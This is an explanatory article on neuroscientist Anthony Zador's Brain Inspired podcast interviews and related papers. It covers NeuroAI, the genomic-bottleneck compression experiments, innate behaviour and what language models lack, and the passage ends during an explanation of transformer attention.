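# Anthony Zador's podcast interviews on neuroscience, AI and AI risk

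## Zador and his recorded conversations

Anthony Zador, usually called Tony, is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology research institute in New York. He studies how circuits of nerve cells produce decisions, and he is a leading advocate of NeuroAI, which uses neuroscience to improve artificial intelligence (AI) and AI to understand brains. In 2019 he published a paper arguing that animals owe most of their abilities to their genomes and relatively little to learning. The same year he and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote an article against the fear that AI systems will try to take over from people.

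Zador discussed his ideas in four episodes of the podcast Brain Inspired between 2019 and 2024. The episodes total a little over five hours. The host, Paul Middlebrooks, works in neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon University. Zador thinks aloud, admits to some mistakes and, once, argues with a colleague who doubts that his programme is a good investment.

### Some machine-learning terms

An artificial neural network is a program that consists of many simple units, each loosely resembling a nerve cell. A unit takes in some numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight w₁ … wₙ, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

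y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The unit sends its result y to other units. A common choice of f changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The weights correspond to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and they store what the network has learned. A large modern network has billions of weights.

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a quantity, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. For a network that names the object in a photograph, the objective function might measure how far its answers are from the correct labels. The computer calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that number. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that helps, and repeats this over many examples. People choose the objective function, and training only fits the weights to it.

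In reinforcement learning, a system acts, occasionally receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward, without being given the correct answers. Its objective function is total reward. A program that learns the board game Go this way may get a single reward, at the end of the game, for winning.

### From neural networks to brain slices and back

Zador earned an M.D. and a Ph.D. at Yale University and did postdoctoral work at the Salk Institute in California, according to The Transmitter's biographical page, *Anthony Zador*. When he was a graduate student in the late 1980s and early 1990s, artificial neural networks and computational neuroscience were "two sides of the same coin", he told Middlebrooks (2024) in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*. The plan was to model how circuits of nerve cells compute, abstract the principle, and use it to build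 better machines. Few people in his circle would have called this AI. The term then meant symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and his colleagues saw their own work as the opposite.

For his thesis, he followed the plan and looked for something that real neurons have and artificial ones lack. He chose computation in dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. In a conference panel recorded for Brain Inspired's *BI 187* (2024), Middlebrooks asked each speaker for a bad idea from their career, and Zador offered this one. He said he had enjoyed the work, but dendrites turned out not to be the key missing ingredient.

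By the time he was a postdoc, Zador had decided that he had to pick one field. Interest in neural networks was waning a little and he saw better opportunities in experiments, so he retrained as an experimentalist and studied synapses in brain slices. When he started his own laboratory, he came to think that neuroscience had paid too little attention to behaviour; many researchers were still recording from anaesthetised animals. His group went on to train rodents in complex decision tasks and to develop MAPseq and BARseq, techniques that convert a brain's wiring into a form that DNA sequencers can read.

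He also started conferences. The first was a small, invitation-only meeting at ski resorts, with science in the morning and evening and skiing in between. It grew into Computational and Systems Neuroscience (COSYNE), which drew almost 1,000 people by the time he spoke to Dattaro (2020), in *Beyond the bench*. He founded COSYNE with Alexandre Pouget, a theoretical neuroscientist. In 2020 Zador added another meeting, From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems (NAISys), which the pandemic delayed from March to November.

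NAISys was an attempt to reunite neuroscience and AI, which Zador had seen separate. In Brain Inspired's *BI 125 Doris Tsao, Tony Zador, Blake Richards* (2022), he recalled that as a student he went every year to the conference now called NeurIPS, today a leading machine-learning meeting, because the same people worked in both fields and it was the only substantial place to present computational neuroscience. By the mid-1990s, the fields had become too different to share a meeting. Richards, a McGill University researcher who organised the 2022 meeting with Zador and Tsao, described a narrower aim. He said neuroscientists were already using AI again to explore the brain, but ideas were not yet flowing back from neuroscience to AI. Cold Spring Harbor also runs a programme that places people with doctorates in AI in its neuroscience laboratories for two years, according to Zador's lecture slides.

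### The word NeuroAI and the history behind it

Zador did not much like the word "NeuroAI" at first. Around 2019 he was writing funding proposals full of long phrases about the intersection of neuroscience and AI, and a colleague, Cat Donaldson, told him they were clumsy. He credits her with getting him to settle on "NeuroAI". When he later searched Google Scholar, he found almost no uses of the term before the mid to late 2010s, and several of the early ones referred to devices that connect brains to computers.

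In *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay in The Transmitter, Zador gives the word two meanings. The first is the use of neural networks as working models of the brain. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman's saying that he did not understand what he could not create, and his favourite example is vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to simple features such as edges. According to Zador, many vision researchers believed for a generation that stacking enough of these feature detectors would explain vision. They learned otherwise when they tried to build a system that way and it did not work.

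The second meaning is the use of neuroscience to build better AI. The essay leaves out AI as a laboratory tool, such as software that tracks animal movements, because any science can use AI that way.

Zador lists many precedents for the second meaning. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer had a chapter on how brain-like the machine was, and its only citation was to a 1943 paper on neural networks by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that learning happens at the synapse. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron applied the idea in a machine that learned from data, and adjustable connections have been central to neural networks ever since. Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired the convolutional neural network, which looks for the same feature at every position in an image and is used in many vision systems. Reinforcement learning drew on the study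 of how animals learn. His most recent example is dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. He compares it to the occasional misfiring of neurons.

Zador's list shows that neuroscience helped AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI could not have advanced without it. In 2022 he said that almost all the major advances in AI came from neuroscience. By 2024 he was making an exception for the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, which he called "almost a counterexample". The list also omits backpropagation, the method by which a computer works out which way to adjust each weight. Richards has studied how a brain might do anything similar, which would hardly be necessary if engineers had copied the method from brains. Zador also grants that the core principle of the convolutional network, that an object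 stays the same object wherever it appears in a picture, might have been reached another way.

### The recordings

The earliest of the four conversations is *BI 034 Tony Zador* (2019) and the latest is *BI 198 Tony Zador* (2024), both from the podcast Brain Inspired.

| Episode | Date | Length | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 034 | 8 May 2019 | 1:18:36 | Zador alone with the host | His paper on innate ability |
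| 125 | 19 January 2022 | 1:11:05 | With Doris Tsao and Blake Richards | The NAISys meeting; evolution, development and learning |
| 187 | 20 April 2024 | 1:03:35 | Panel of six at COSYNE in Lisbon, with audience questions | Whether neuroscience and AI still help each other |
| 198 | 11 November 2024 | 1:35:04 | Zador alone with the host | What AI could still take from neuroscience |

Episode 034 has audio and some notes but no published transcript. The host's summary, which also appears on the page for Brain Inspired's *BI 035 Tim Behrens*, covers Zador's idea that DNA passes a compressed store of innate information to the brain, the founding of COSYNE, his work on hearing and decisions in rodents, and his plan to map brain wiring with DNA barcodes. The paper under discussion was *A Critique of Pure Learning*, according to a copy of the show notes at Digital Podcast. None of this mentions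 AI risk, but we can infer little from that, because a few lines of notes cannot cover 78 minutes of talk and the episode came out some months before the article with LeCun.

The other three conversations can be checked, and they contain no discussion of an AI takeover or human extinction. The closest they come is at the very end of the 2024 panel, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, predicted that in 2044 people would be debating whether AIs are moral patients (beings whose interests count morally). Zador did not pursue the point. Readers can find his view of takeover in his writing.

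The transcripts vary in quality. The one for episode 198 is lightly edited and reads well. Software produced those for episodes 125 and 187, with errors such as "nicest" for NAISys, "cosign" for COSYNE and "weasel" for Wiesel. The panel transcript identifies speakers only by letter and sometimes uses the same letter for a panellist and an audience member. The gist of the transcripts is usually clear, but their exact wording is a poor basis for fine distinctions.

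Unscripted talk is also imprecise about details. Speaking in 2022, Zador dated von Neumann's report to "around 47 or something", but in the essay, where he could look it up, he gave 1945. When a conversation and a publication differ on a fact, the publication is more reliable. Conversations are better for learning which arguments he turns to first and how firmly he holds them.

Middlebrooks is also a friendly interviewer. He opened episode 198 by thanking Zador for introducing him to The Transmitter, the neuroscience publication that now backs the podcast and lists Zador as a contributing editor. He does push back, as when he suggested at the panel that neuroscientists "desperately want" AI to take an interest in them, but he seldom stays on an objection for long. When he asked whether a long paper setting out the NeuroAI programme had met resistance, Zador said it had not, because the many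 people who think the programme is a waste of time ignore it.

A few other recordings exist, mostly lectures. Zador spoke on his theory of the genome at NeurIPS, with ten minutes of live questions that Richards moderated (Zador (2020), in *The Genomic Bottleneck*), and covered similar ground in a talk for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit (Zador, in *Brain Wiring through the Genomic Bottleneck*). He later gave a public lecture at Stony Brook University on the limits of making AI models larger. Episode 198 appears to be his latest long podcast interview, and his newer statements are in print. They include a paper with some thirty co-authors (Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*) and a short essay (Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*). In the essay he compares what AI offers neuroscience with the epicycles of ancient astronomy,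 which gave predictions for a thousand years without understanding.

### The argument with Pouget

The Lisbon panel is the only recording in which anyone argues against Zador's programme at length. Pouget has disagreed with him about it for years, though the two agree on more than the billing suggests. Pouget accepts that neuroscience had a great influence on AI, but objects that all of Zador's examples are 40 or 50 years old. He said one would be "hard pressed" to name a modern idea from neuroscience that is influencing AI, whereas he could give a very long list of ideas from machine learning that have changed how neuroscientists work. When another panellist spoke of a pendulum swinging between the fields, Pouget disagreed, saying that in his experience it had been a one-way highway for 30 years.

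He then asked whether a public funder with $100 million should pay for neuroscience in the hope of a new wave of AI, or pay AI researchers to help neuroscience with theory and data analysis. Pouget favoured the second. Zador answered that $100 million would train about one large language model. Pouget replied that he meant bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health, not Google.

Pouget also cited hiring as evidence. He said people in London were saying that neuroscientists should no longer apply to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Four people from his own group were at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and none were doing neuroscience. Kim Stachenfeld, who works at DeepMind, largely confirmed the trend, saying that neuroscience there was shrinking a lot but was not entirely dead. She said many of her colleagues had moved to machine learning, and those who remained mostly used AI to study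 the brain, whereas the team's original purpose had been to understand the brain in order to build AI.

Zador's best reply was a comparison with biotechnology. Biotech companies turn discoveries into products and mostly leave risky basic research to universities, where most projects fail and a few matter enormously. He said AI was settling into the same division of labour, with companies looking three to five years ahead. He did not expect a finding about some molecule in the brain to deliver the next 20% improvement in a model. He saw three possibilities. First, scaling up current methods might be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine able to do anything a person can do, and there would then be no reason to consult neuroscience. Second, something might be missing, and engineers would find it by themselves. Third, current methods might stop yielding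 progress, and the missing piece would be something already present in nature. He is betting on the third, which he called a hypothesis.

If Zador is right about the pipeline, companies would be dropping neuroscience at this stage anyway, so the hiring figures don't show which of the two men is right. Pouget's demand for a recent example is harder to meet. Dropout is more recent than he acknowledges, but it draws on a loose idea about randomness rather than a particular discovery. On the panel, Zador suggested energy use, since a brain runs on 20 or 30 watts while training a large model takes vastly more. Brains have solved that problem, but the example doesn't yet give engineers a mechanism to copy.

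Agüera y Arcas supported Zador by pointing out that ideas spread slowly. Hubel and Wiesel's findings were already old in 2017, when convolutional networks were still the state of the art. This is true, but it also makes the bet very hard to lose, because any period without results can be explained as a delay.

Pouget allowed that the mammalian cortex might still hold something useful for AI, since current networks have nothing like its many cell types, its layers or its rich feedback between areas. But many laboratories had been looking, he said, and had found nothing very convincing. If he had to bet on who would influence AI over the next couple of decades, he would choose cognitive scientists over neuroscientists. What neuroscience can offer AI was still under discussion more than two years later, when The Transmitter interviewed the neuroscientist David Sussillo about how neuroscience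 and AI have diverged and where they might yet meet (*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, 2026).

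## How much of intelligence is inborn

Zador claims that animals owe most of their abilities to their genomes, and he bases his bet that nature holds something AI still lacks on this claim. He set out the full argument in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) and defended it with few changes in the 2022 and 2024 interviews.

### No time to learn

Zador's argument starts from how few labelled examples children need. One program that answers questions about pictures needed more than 10⁷ of them. By Zador's rough count, a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to collect as many. Many AI researchers, including LeCun, concluded that children must have some powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience, which is plentiful. Zador doesn't rule this out, but he thinks other animals show that it can't be the whole answer. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel jumps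 from tree to tree within months, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. These animals have even less data to learn from than a child does.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason for inborn ability. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one has 98% of its adult performance at birth and the other has 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. The first will win, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

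The best evidence comes from animals that had no chance to learn. One species of mouse digs long burrows with an emergency exit, while a closely related species digs simpler ones. Pups of the first species still build the exit when mice of the second species raise them. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), with Zador and Richards as senior authors, cites a more striking experiment in which researchers blocked all neuronal activity in fish during development. The fish could swim and respond properly to visual stimuli as soon as the activity returned.

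These cases show that some complex behaviour is inborn, but they don't measure how much. "Most" is Zador's judgement from examples, and it is strongest for insects and weakest for people. He accepts that people are an exception. In Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), which Cold Spring Harbor helped to fund, he said they spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do. When Middlebrooks asked in 2024 why babies take so long to walk, Zador guessed that those who walked before they had much sense had come to harm.

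When Middlebrooks teased Zador two years earlier about hating learning, Zador replied that learning obviously exists, but that people outside neuroscience credit it with much that no individual learned. He makes the point more bluntly in a heading in his lecture slides, "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." On this view, animals have a very good starting point but no secret learning algorithm.

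### Learning as more development

Zador sees no sharp line between learning and brain development. Long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, is the leading candidate for how brains store memories, and some of the earliest findings about it came from studies of development. In the 2022 Brain Inspired conversation, he suggested that evolution reused for learning the rules that wire the young brain through neural activity. By 2024 he was calling learning an extension of development. The better an animal's priors (its built-in biases towards certain solutions), the less information it needs from the world. At the extreme, it needs none and the ability is inborn.

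Richards agrees, but he has a test for telling learning apart from a genetic programme. When he studied how activity changes the visual system of tadpoles, people would ask whether he was just watching a genetic programme that needs some activity to run. He answered by checking whether different stimuli produced different changes. If they did, the wiring reflected what the tadpole had seen, and he was willing to call that learning.

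Justin Wood's research on chicks is the only work that anyone put to Zador as a direct challenge. Wood raises the chicks in automated boxes from the moment they hatch, with complete control over what they see and can do. According to Middlebrooks, Wood began as a firm believer in inborn knowledge, but his findings led him to think that everything is learned. Middlebrooks did not describe a particular result. Zador, who hadn't heard of the work, said that the answer to nature or nurture is always "both". He then said that Wood was wrong, but immediately admitted that he had no idea and promised to look at the research.

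That is not a rebuttal, but the experiments as Middlebrooks described them would be hard to use to argue for learning alone. Controlled rearing can show that a chick's abilities depend on what it has seen, which would pass Richards's test, but not that the chick started with nothing. A brain that learns a lot from a few days in a box must be well prepared to learn from them, so Zador and Wood would have to argue about the extent of that preparation.

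### Too many connections for one genome

If genomes specify circuits, they have very little space to do it in. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To list a connection, one has to name the neuron at the other end, and picking one out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The full list therefore needs

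10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador wrote that the genome was "at least six orders of magnitude too small", which slightly overstates his own figures. His colleague Koulakov, in *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, sets the one-gigabyte genome against 400 terabytes for the connections of the cortex alone, a factor of 400,000. The conclusion would survive an error of a hundredfold.

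The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with a yes or no for every pair of neurons would have 302² ≈ 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome could hold more than 2,000 such tables. In 2019 Zador treated the worm as a case where a genome can store the wiring as a lookup table. By 2022 he had changed his mind and said that even the worm's genome doesn't store it that way. The genome contains rules for development, and he expects nobody to find a list of connections in any genome.

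A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. In 2022 Zador also estimated that the difference between a human brain and a macaque's comes to around one megabyte, which would fit on an old floppy disk. That would be about four million letters of DNA, or just over 0.1% of the genome. He didn't explain how he reached this figure, so it is best taken as a rough guess. He finds its small size encouraging, because he had worried that the brain might be an endless bag of tricks. But a short set of rules can still be very hard to find. He also roughly estimates that 10³⁰ individuals contributed to the human genome over the course of evolution.

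The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but that doesn't show how much behaviour its rules can produce. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, said in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022) that some AI researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same gigabyte. They think it is too little information to matter, so intelligence must come from learning. To choose between these readings, we need to know how much useful ability a short set of rules can encode.

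### Neither hand-built nor learned from scratch

Richards said in 2022 that Zador had convinced him that, for most species, much of what we call learning was really optimisation over the course of evolution. But he didn't think it followed that engineers should build knowledge into their machines by hand. No engineer had designed the results of that optimisation, he said, and people had tried to hand-design features for 50 years and had failed.

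Zador agreed, and described an alternative to both designing features by hand and learning everything anew each time. Engineers could use an optimisation algorithm to find a good set of priors, then reuse them for every new network. The algorithm needn't copy evolution, which he called "lousy" because it has no gradient, meaning no calculation of which small changes would help. Evolution succeeded only through enormous numbers of individuals, whereas engineers have gradients and, in his view, should use them.

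Zador's laboratory has also tried copying an animal's wiring directly. He told Nautilus that Nikhil Bhattasali, a student there, gave an artificial network the wiring of about two dozen neurons from the worm *C. elegans*, and that it learned to swim much faster than a network without that wiring. This supports the idea that good wiring speeds learning, but the method relied on an existing map of the worm's neurons.

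### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) put the third route into practice in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small neural network, the "genome", to generate all the weights of a much larger network that does the task.

An invented example shows the trick. Take a network of 1,000 neurons in which any neuron may connect to any other, so that it has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights. Give each neuron a label of ten binary digits, which is enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To find the weight from neuron 5 to neuron 700, feed the labels 0000000101 and 1010111100 into the small network, which has 20 inputs, and read off the single number that comes out. Repeat this for every pair. If the small network has 40 hidden units, its parameters are

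(20 × 40) + 40 + 40 + 1 = 881

counting the weights into the hidden units, one adjustable offset for each of them, the weights to the output, and the output's own offset. So 881 numbers generate a million, a compression of about 1,100 times. The price is that nobody can set the million weights independently. A change to any of the 881 parameters may shift a great many of them, so only regular patterns of wiring are possible.

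The difficulty is to find a pattern that is both regular and useful. Shuvaev and colleagues write the goal as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the genome, E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error, in a loop:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
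2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximation.
4. Go back to the first step, 500 times in all.

The first step represents learning within a lifetime, and the whole loop represents evolution. The researchers tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Random guessing would score 10% on either.

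| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated MNIST weights reduced accuracy to chance, so their arrangement mattered, not just their general size. The method also worked for networks that play video games. On BeamRider, a shooting game, a network compressed about 3,500 times initially played nearly as well as a fully trained one.

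The results on transfer, where a network trained for one task gets a head start on another, are more mixed than Zador made them sound. He told Middlebrooks that compression led to better transfer because it throws away the junk and keeps what is important. But a network that started from a genome for MNIST digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. A CIFAR-10 genome helped with photographs of house numbers only as much as copying all the weights directly, although it used 92 times fewer parameters. Compression worked better than direct copying when only the early layers, which detect simple features, were transferred. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning down.

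The most suggestive result came from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for running forward. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. Networks compressed only 4.9 times by passing through the genome ran normally. When gravity was raised by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster. Here the bottleneck acted as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a system from fitting the quirks of its training. Zador had suspected this in 2019. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have made the human genome bigger, and the human genome's small size may be an advantage.

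The experiment has limits, most of which the authors acknowledge. Compressed CIFAR-10 networks performed better at the start but then learned no faster than others. The trained weights feed back into the genome, as if parents passed on what they had learned, which real genomes don't allow. Large networks also have many redundant weights, and engineers can often delete 90% of them with little loss in performance. The networks were compressed a hundred or a few thousand times, far less than the several hundred thousand times that a human brain seems to need. The neuron labels scale well, since 10¹¹ neurons would need only 37 binary digits each, but nobody knows whether a small enough genome could generate an intelligent network.

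*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a follow-up that used a different method, supports the same conclusion. It applied the idea to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, and found much more compressible weights with no loss of performance on two tasks. But an earlier group that tried to evolve learning rules through a genomic bottleneck found the combined optimisation difficult, according to *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026).

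### From wiring rules to growth

Real genomes don't hand out a label to every neuron. In the model of Lachi and colleagues, neurons come in types, and the genome stores only an average strength and a spread for each pair of types. The weight from neuron *a* of type *i* to neuron *b* of type *j* is then a random draw:

W ~ Normal(μᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼ²)

With 20 types there are 400 pairs and 800 numbers to store, however many neurons there are. One genome now yields many different brains. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this random version did better than the 2024 method at high compression and worse at low compression, so the researchers suggested that randomness helps most in big brains. They also drew 100 controllers from one genome for a simulated four-legged walker and tested each with normal and with lengthened legs. The controllers varied widely in how well they handled each body, so a population could contain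 some that cope when conditions change. Even without compression, the model earned only about 75% of an ordinary network's reward on the walker and 45% on HalfCheetah.

Hiesinger objects that genomes encode a process of growth and no wiring at all, whether as a list of connections or as rules for which neurons connect. His favourite illustration is rule 110, which takes a row of black and white squares and produces the next row from a few fixed instructions. The pattern never settles into repetition, and mathematicians have proved that no general shortcut can predict it, so one has to run the rule to see the result. Hiesinger thinks brains are like this, and that a machine with anything like human intelligence would have to grow.

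Rule 110 proves that some simple rules allow no shortcut, but not that brain development is one of them. Hiesinger calls Rule 110 a poor model of development. He also acknowledges that simulating growth inside an evolutionary loop takes orders of magnitude more computing than deep learning and that, as of 2022, it had never produced better results on any single task.

In 2022 Zador agreed with Hiesinger that development turns genomes into circuits, but wasn't sure that studying it would explain how circuits compute. By 2024, after the two had met, he said that he had come round to Hiesinger's view and that they were "100% aligned". He admitted that he had long avoided the subject because it looked like a list of molecules to memorise. But Zador still wants to extract a few principles from development and leave out the rest, as in his idea of training robots through a sequence of developmental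 stages, while Hiesinger doubts that the full process can be avoided.

Zador is most interested in recursion, in which one small set of rules applies repeatedly as a single cell becomes many. In 2024 he was working with Stan Kerstjens, a postdoctoral researcher in his lab, on artificial networks that grow this way and solve tasks, though he didn't yet know whether they would be more efficient. The results they have published together since then concern real brains. In *A lineage-based model of scalable positional information in vertebrate brain development*, Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues (2026) ask how cells in a growing brain get information about their position, given that chemical signals fade over distance. They propose that cells inherit much of this information from their ancestors. Kerstjens compares this to families who settle near their parents, so that relatives end up as neighbours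 across a country, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A new theory of brain development*. The team found supporting patterns of gene activity in mice and zebrafish.

This finding is about biology, and applying it to AI is still a hope. Artificial networks grown from one cell remain tiny. The one in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* had seven neurons and 13 connections.

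### Large pretrained models and the third route

Companies now train a large model once, at great expense, and adapt it to many tasks. This seems a lot like finding priors by optimisation and reusing them, a resemblance Zador noticed in 2022. He said language networks had become so expensive to train that people had to stop starting from scratch, and he thought the lesson applied far more generally.

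Zador draws a closer resemblance in his 2019 paper, where he suggests that supervised learning in artificial networks could just as well be called "supervised evolution", because the training has to cover both what evolution did for animals and what an animal learns in its lifetime. If so, it is unfair to compare a model's training data with a child's experience alone. The model's initial training, which takes a lot of computation, corresponds to evolution, and the few examples it then needs for a new task are closer to what a child needs. This makes the puzzle about children with which Zador began much less puzzling.

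Zador's remaining point is about compression. Ordinary transfer learning passes on all or most of a network's weights, while animals pass on only what fits in the genome, and he expects this bottleneck to favour wiring that generalises better. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 200 times the size of the human genome. Large pretrained models therefore follow Zador's third route without the bottleneck, yet they are useful for a huge range of tasks. The case for adding a bottleneck rests on the early-layer and HalfCheetah results, both from networks that are tiny by current standards.

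## What language models lack and what general intelligence would require

Zador did not expect large language models to work, because he thought they could never be any good without grounding, the tie between words and experience of the physical world. He told Middlebrooks in 2024 that he had been wrong. He had been "doubling down" on this belief until the week he first tried ChatGPT, and had argued with people at DeepMind and Google who were already using such models and told him that they worked.

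Zador had been more careful in print. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) set out the NeuroAI programme shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and Nature Communications published it in 2023. Zador conceived the paper and wrote the first draft. Its 27 authors include LeCun and, despite what he later said in Lisbon, Pouget. The paper granted that language models could hold "surprisingly cogent conversations", but said they still struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they lacked grounding.

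### The spaghetti test

Zador's favourite way to catch out a language model was to ask what the problem is with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. He thought the answer required some knowledge of the physical world. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, failed, and he felt "pretty smug". Then GPT-4 gave a long and sensible explanation, and he hasn't since found a similar question that it gets wrong.

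Zador concluded that language is, in some sense, a closed system. Mathematicians call the whole numbers closed under addition because adding two of them always gives another whole number. Similarly, he thinks one can get from almost any question in words to a reasonable answer in words without anything else. He doubts that anyone would have learned this without building a language model.

The comparison is loose, because closure under addition can be proved, whereas Zador is generalising from his failure to find exceptions. A more modest explanation is that people have written a great deal about things that snap and bend, so a model can learn from their written experience. GPT-4 is also an imperfect test of what a model can learn from words alone, because OpenAI built it to accept images as well as text.

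Zador gave little weight to the models' remaining failures. It didn't bother him that a model can't add large numbers, since he can only do it himself by following a procedure. Critics such as Gary Marcus point out that when someone changes the details of the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a model may still give the standard answer. Zador replied that plenty of lazy people would do the same.

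He took errors in vision more seriously. In his March 2025 lecture at Stony Brook, he said that AI systems recognise cows in grassy fields but may mistake cows on a beach for camels, according to SBU News' *Mind Brain Lecture*. He said such errors "reveal something fundamental" about how AI generalises. The two reactions are consistent if the important question is whether a person would make the same mistake. A person in a hurry might get the river puzzle wrong but would be unlikely to mistake a cow for a camel because it was standing on sand.

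Zador has since returned to grounding, but gives it a smaller role in his argument. In a 2026 paper, he and colleagues wrote that a child who learns the word "heavy" has already spent months picking things up, while a language model has only the words that appear around it in text. They also link hallucinations, the confident false statements that models produce, to the lack of a grounded picture of the world to check answers against. He now accepts that a machine can talk well without grounding, but expects it to need grounding to act. The paper is modest evidence that a machine can talk well without grounding, because he and two colleagues drafted it with help from Claude, a language model.

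### A late addition to evolution

Zador expects language models to have limits because language is only "a tiny bit of what we do". He dates it to the last few hundred thousand years, or a million at most, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. Perception and movement evolved over the rest of that time, which he thinks is why they feel effortless to us and are so hard to engineer. He had made the point with household chores in 2019, in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Understanding the animal brain could help robots wash your dishes*. The idea is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought a "new trick" resting on much older skills.

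The 2022 paper turned this into a research plan. If animals already have the basic ingredients of intelligence, then most of the work of building general AI is matching their perception and movement, and the last step to human ability should be much smaller. Zador and colleagues proposed to measure progress with an "embodied Turing test". A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. An artificial animal would pass the embodied version if its behaviour were indistinguishable from the real animal's, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. No system was close to passing. Researchers would start with worms and flies, move on to fish, rodents and primates, and do much of the work with simulated bodies.

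Since then AI has progressed in nearly the opposite order. By 2026 language models were solving open problems in mathematics, as Zador and colleagues acknowledge, while no robot could clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. This supports Moravec's claim that physical skill is hard to engineer. But at least for machines that can learn from human writing, it evidently refutes his other claim, which the 2022 paper quotes with approval, that abstract thought is effective only because sensorimotor knowledge supports it. How long ago an ability evolved is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to engineer. Insects evolved flight hundreds of millions of years ago, yet people achieved it with an engine and fixed wings.

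### The most birdlike bird

The usual objection to Zador's programme is that engineers don't design better planes by studying birds, so AI researchers needn't study brains. LeCun likes to answer that aerospace engineers do study birds, and Zador defers to him on this. Zador's own answer is that it depends on what you want to build. A 747 can carry tons of cargo for thousands of miles, which no bird can do, just as computers can multiply numbers that no person could. But people who want AGI want to reproduce human ability, which in the analogy means building "the most birdlike bird we can". Anyone who wanted a machine to fly quietly through a forest and snatch a fish from the water, using little energy, would do well to study birds closely.

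That is a good reason to look at brains, but it doesn't follow that engineers have to, because very different machinery can produce the same ability. The 2026 paper mentions learned controllers that race drones at champion level, and drones fly with rotors instead of wings. Language models are a more important example, since Zador himself thinks they work quite unlike a brain.

He told Middlebrooks that transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain, and that they succeed because they suit today's graphics chips, which do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The central operation in a transformer is called attention. For each word *i*, the network multiplies signals from pairs of words to score how relevant every word *j* is to it. It converts the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information vⱼ that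 the words carry:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

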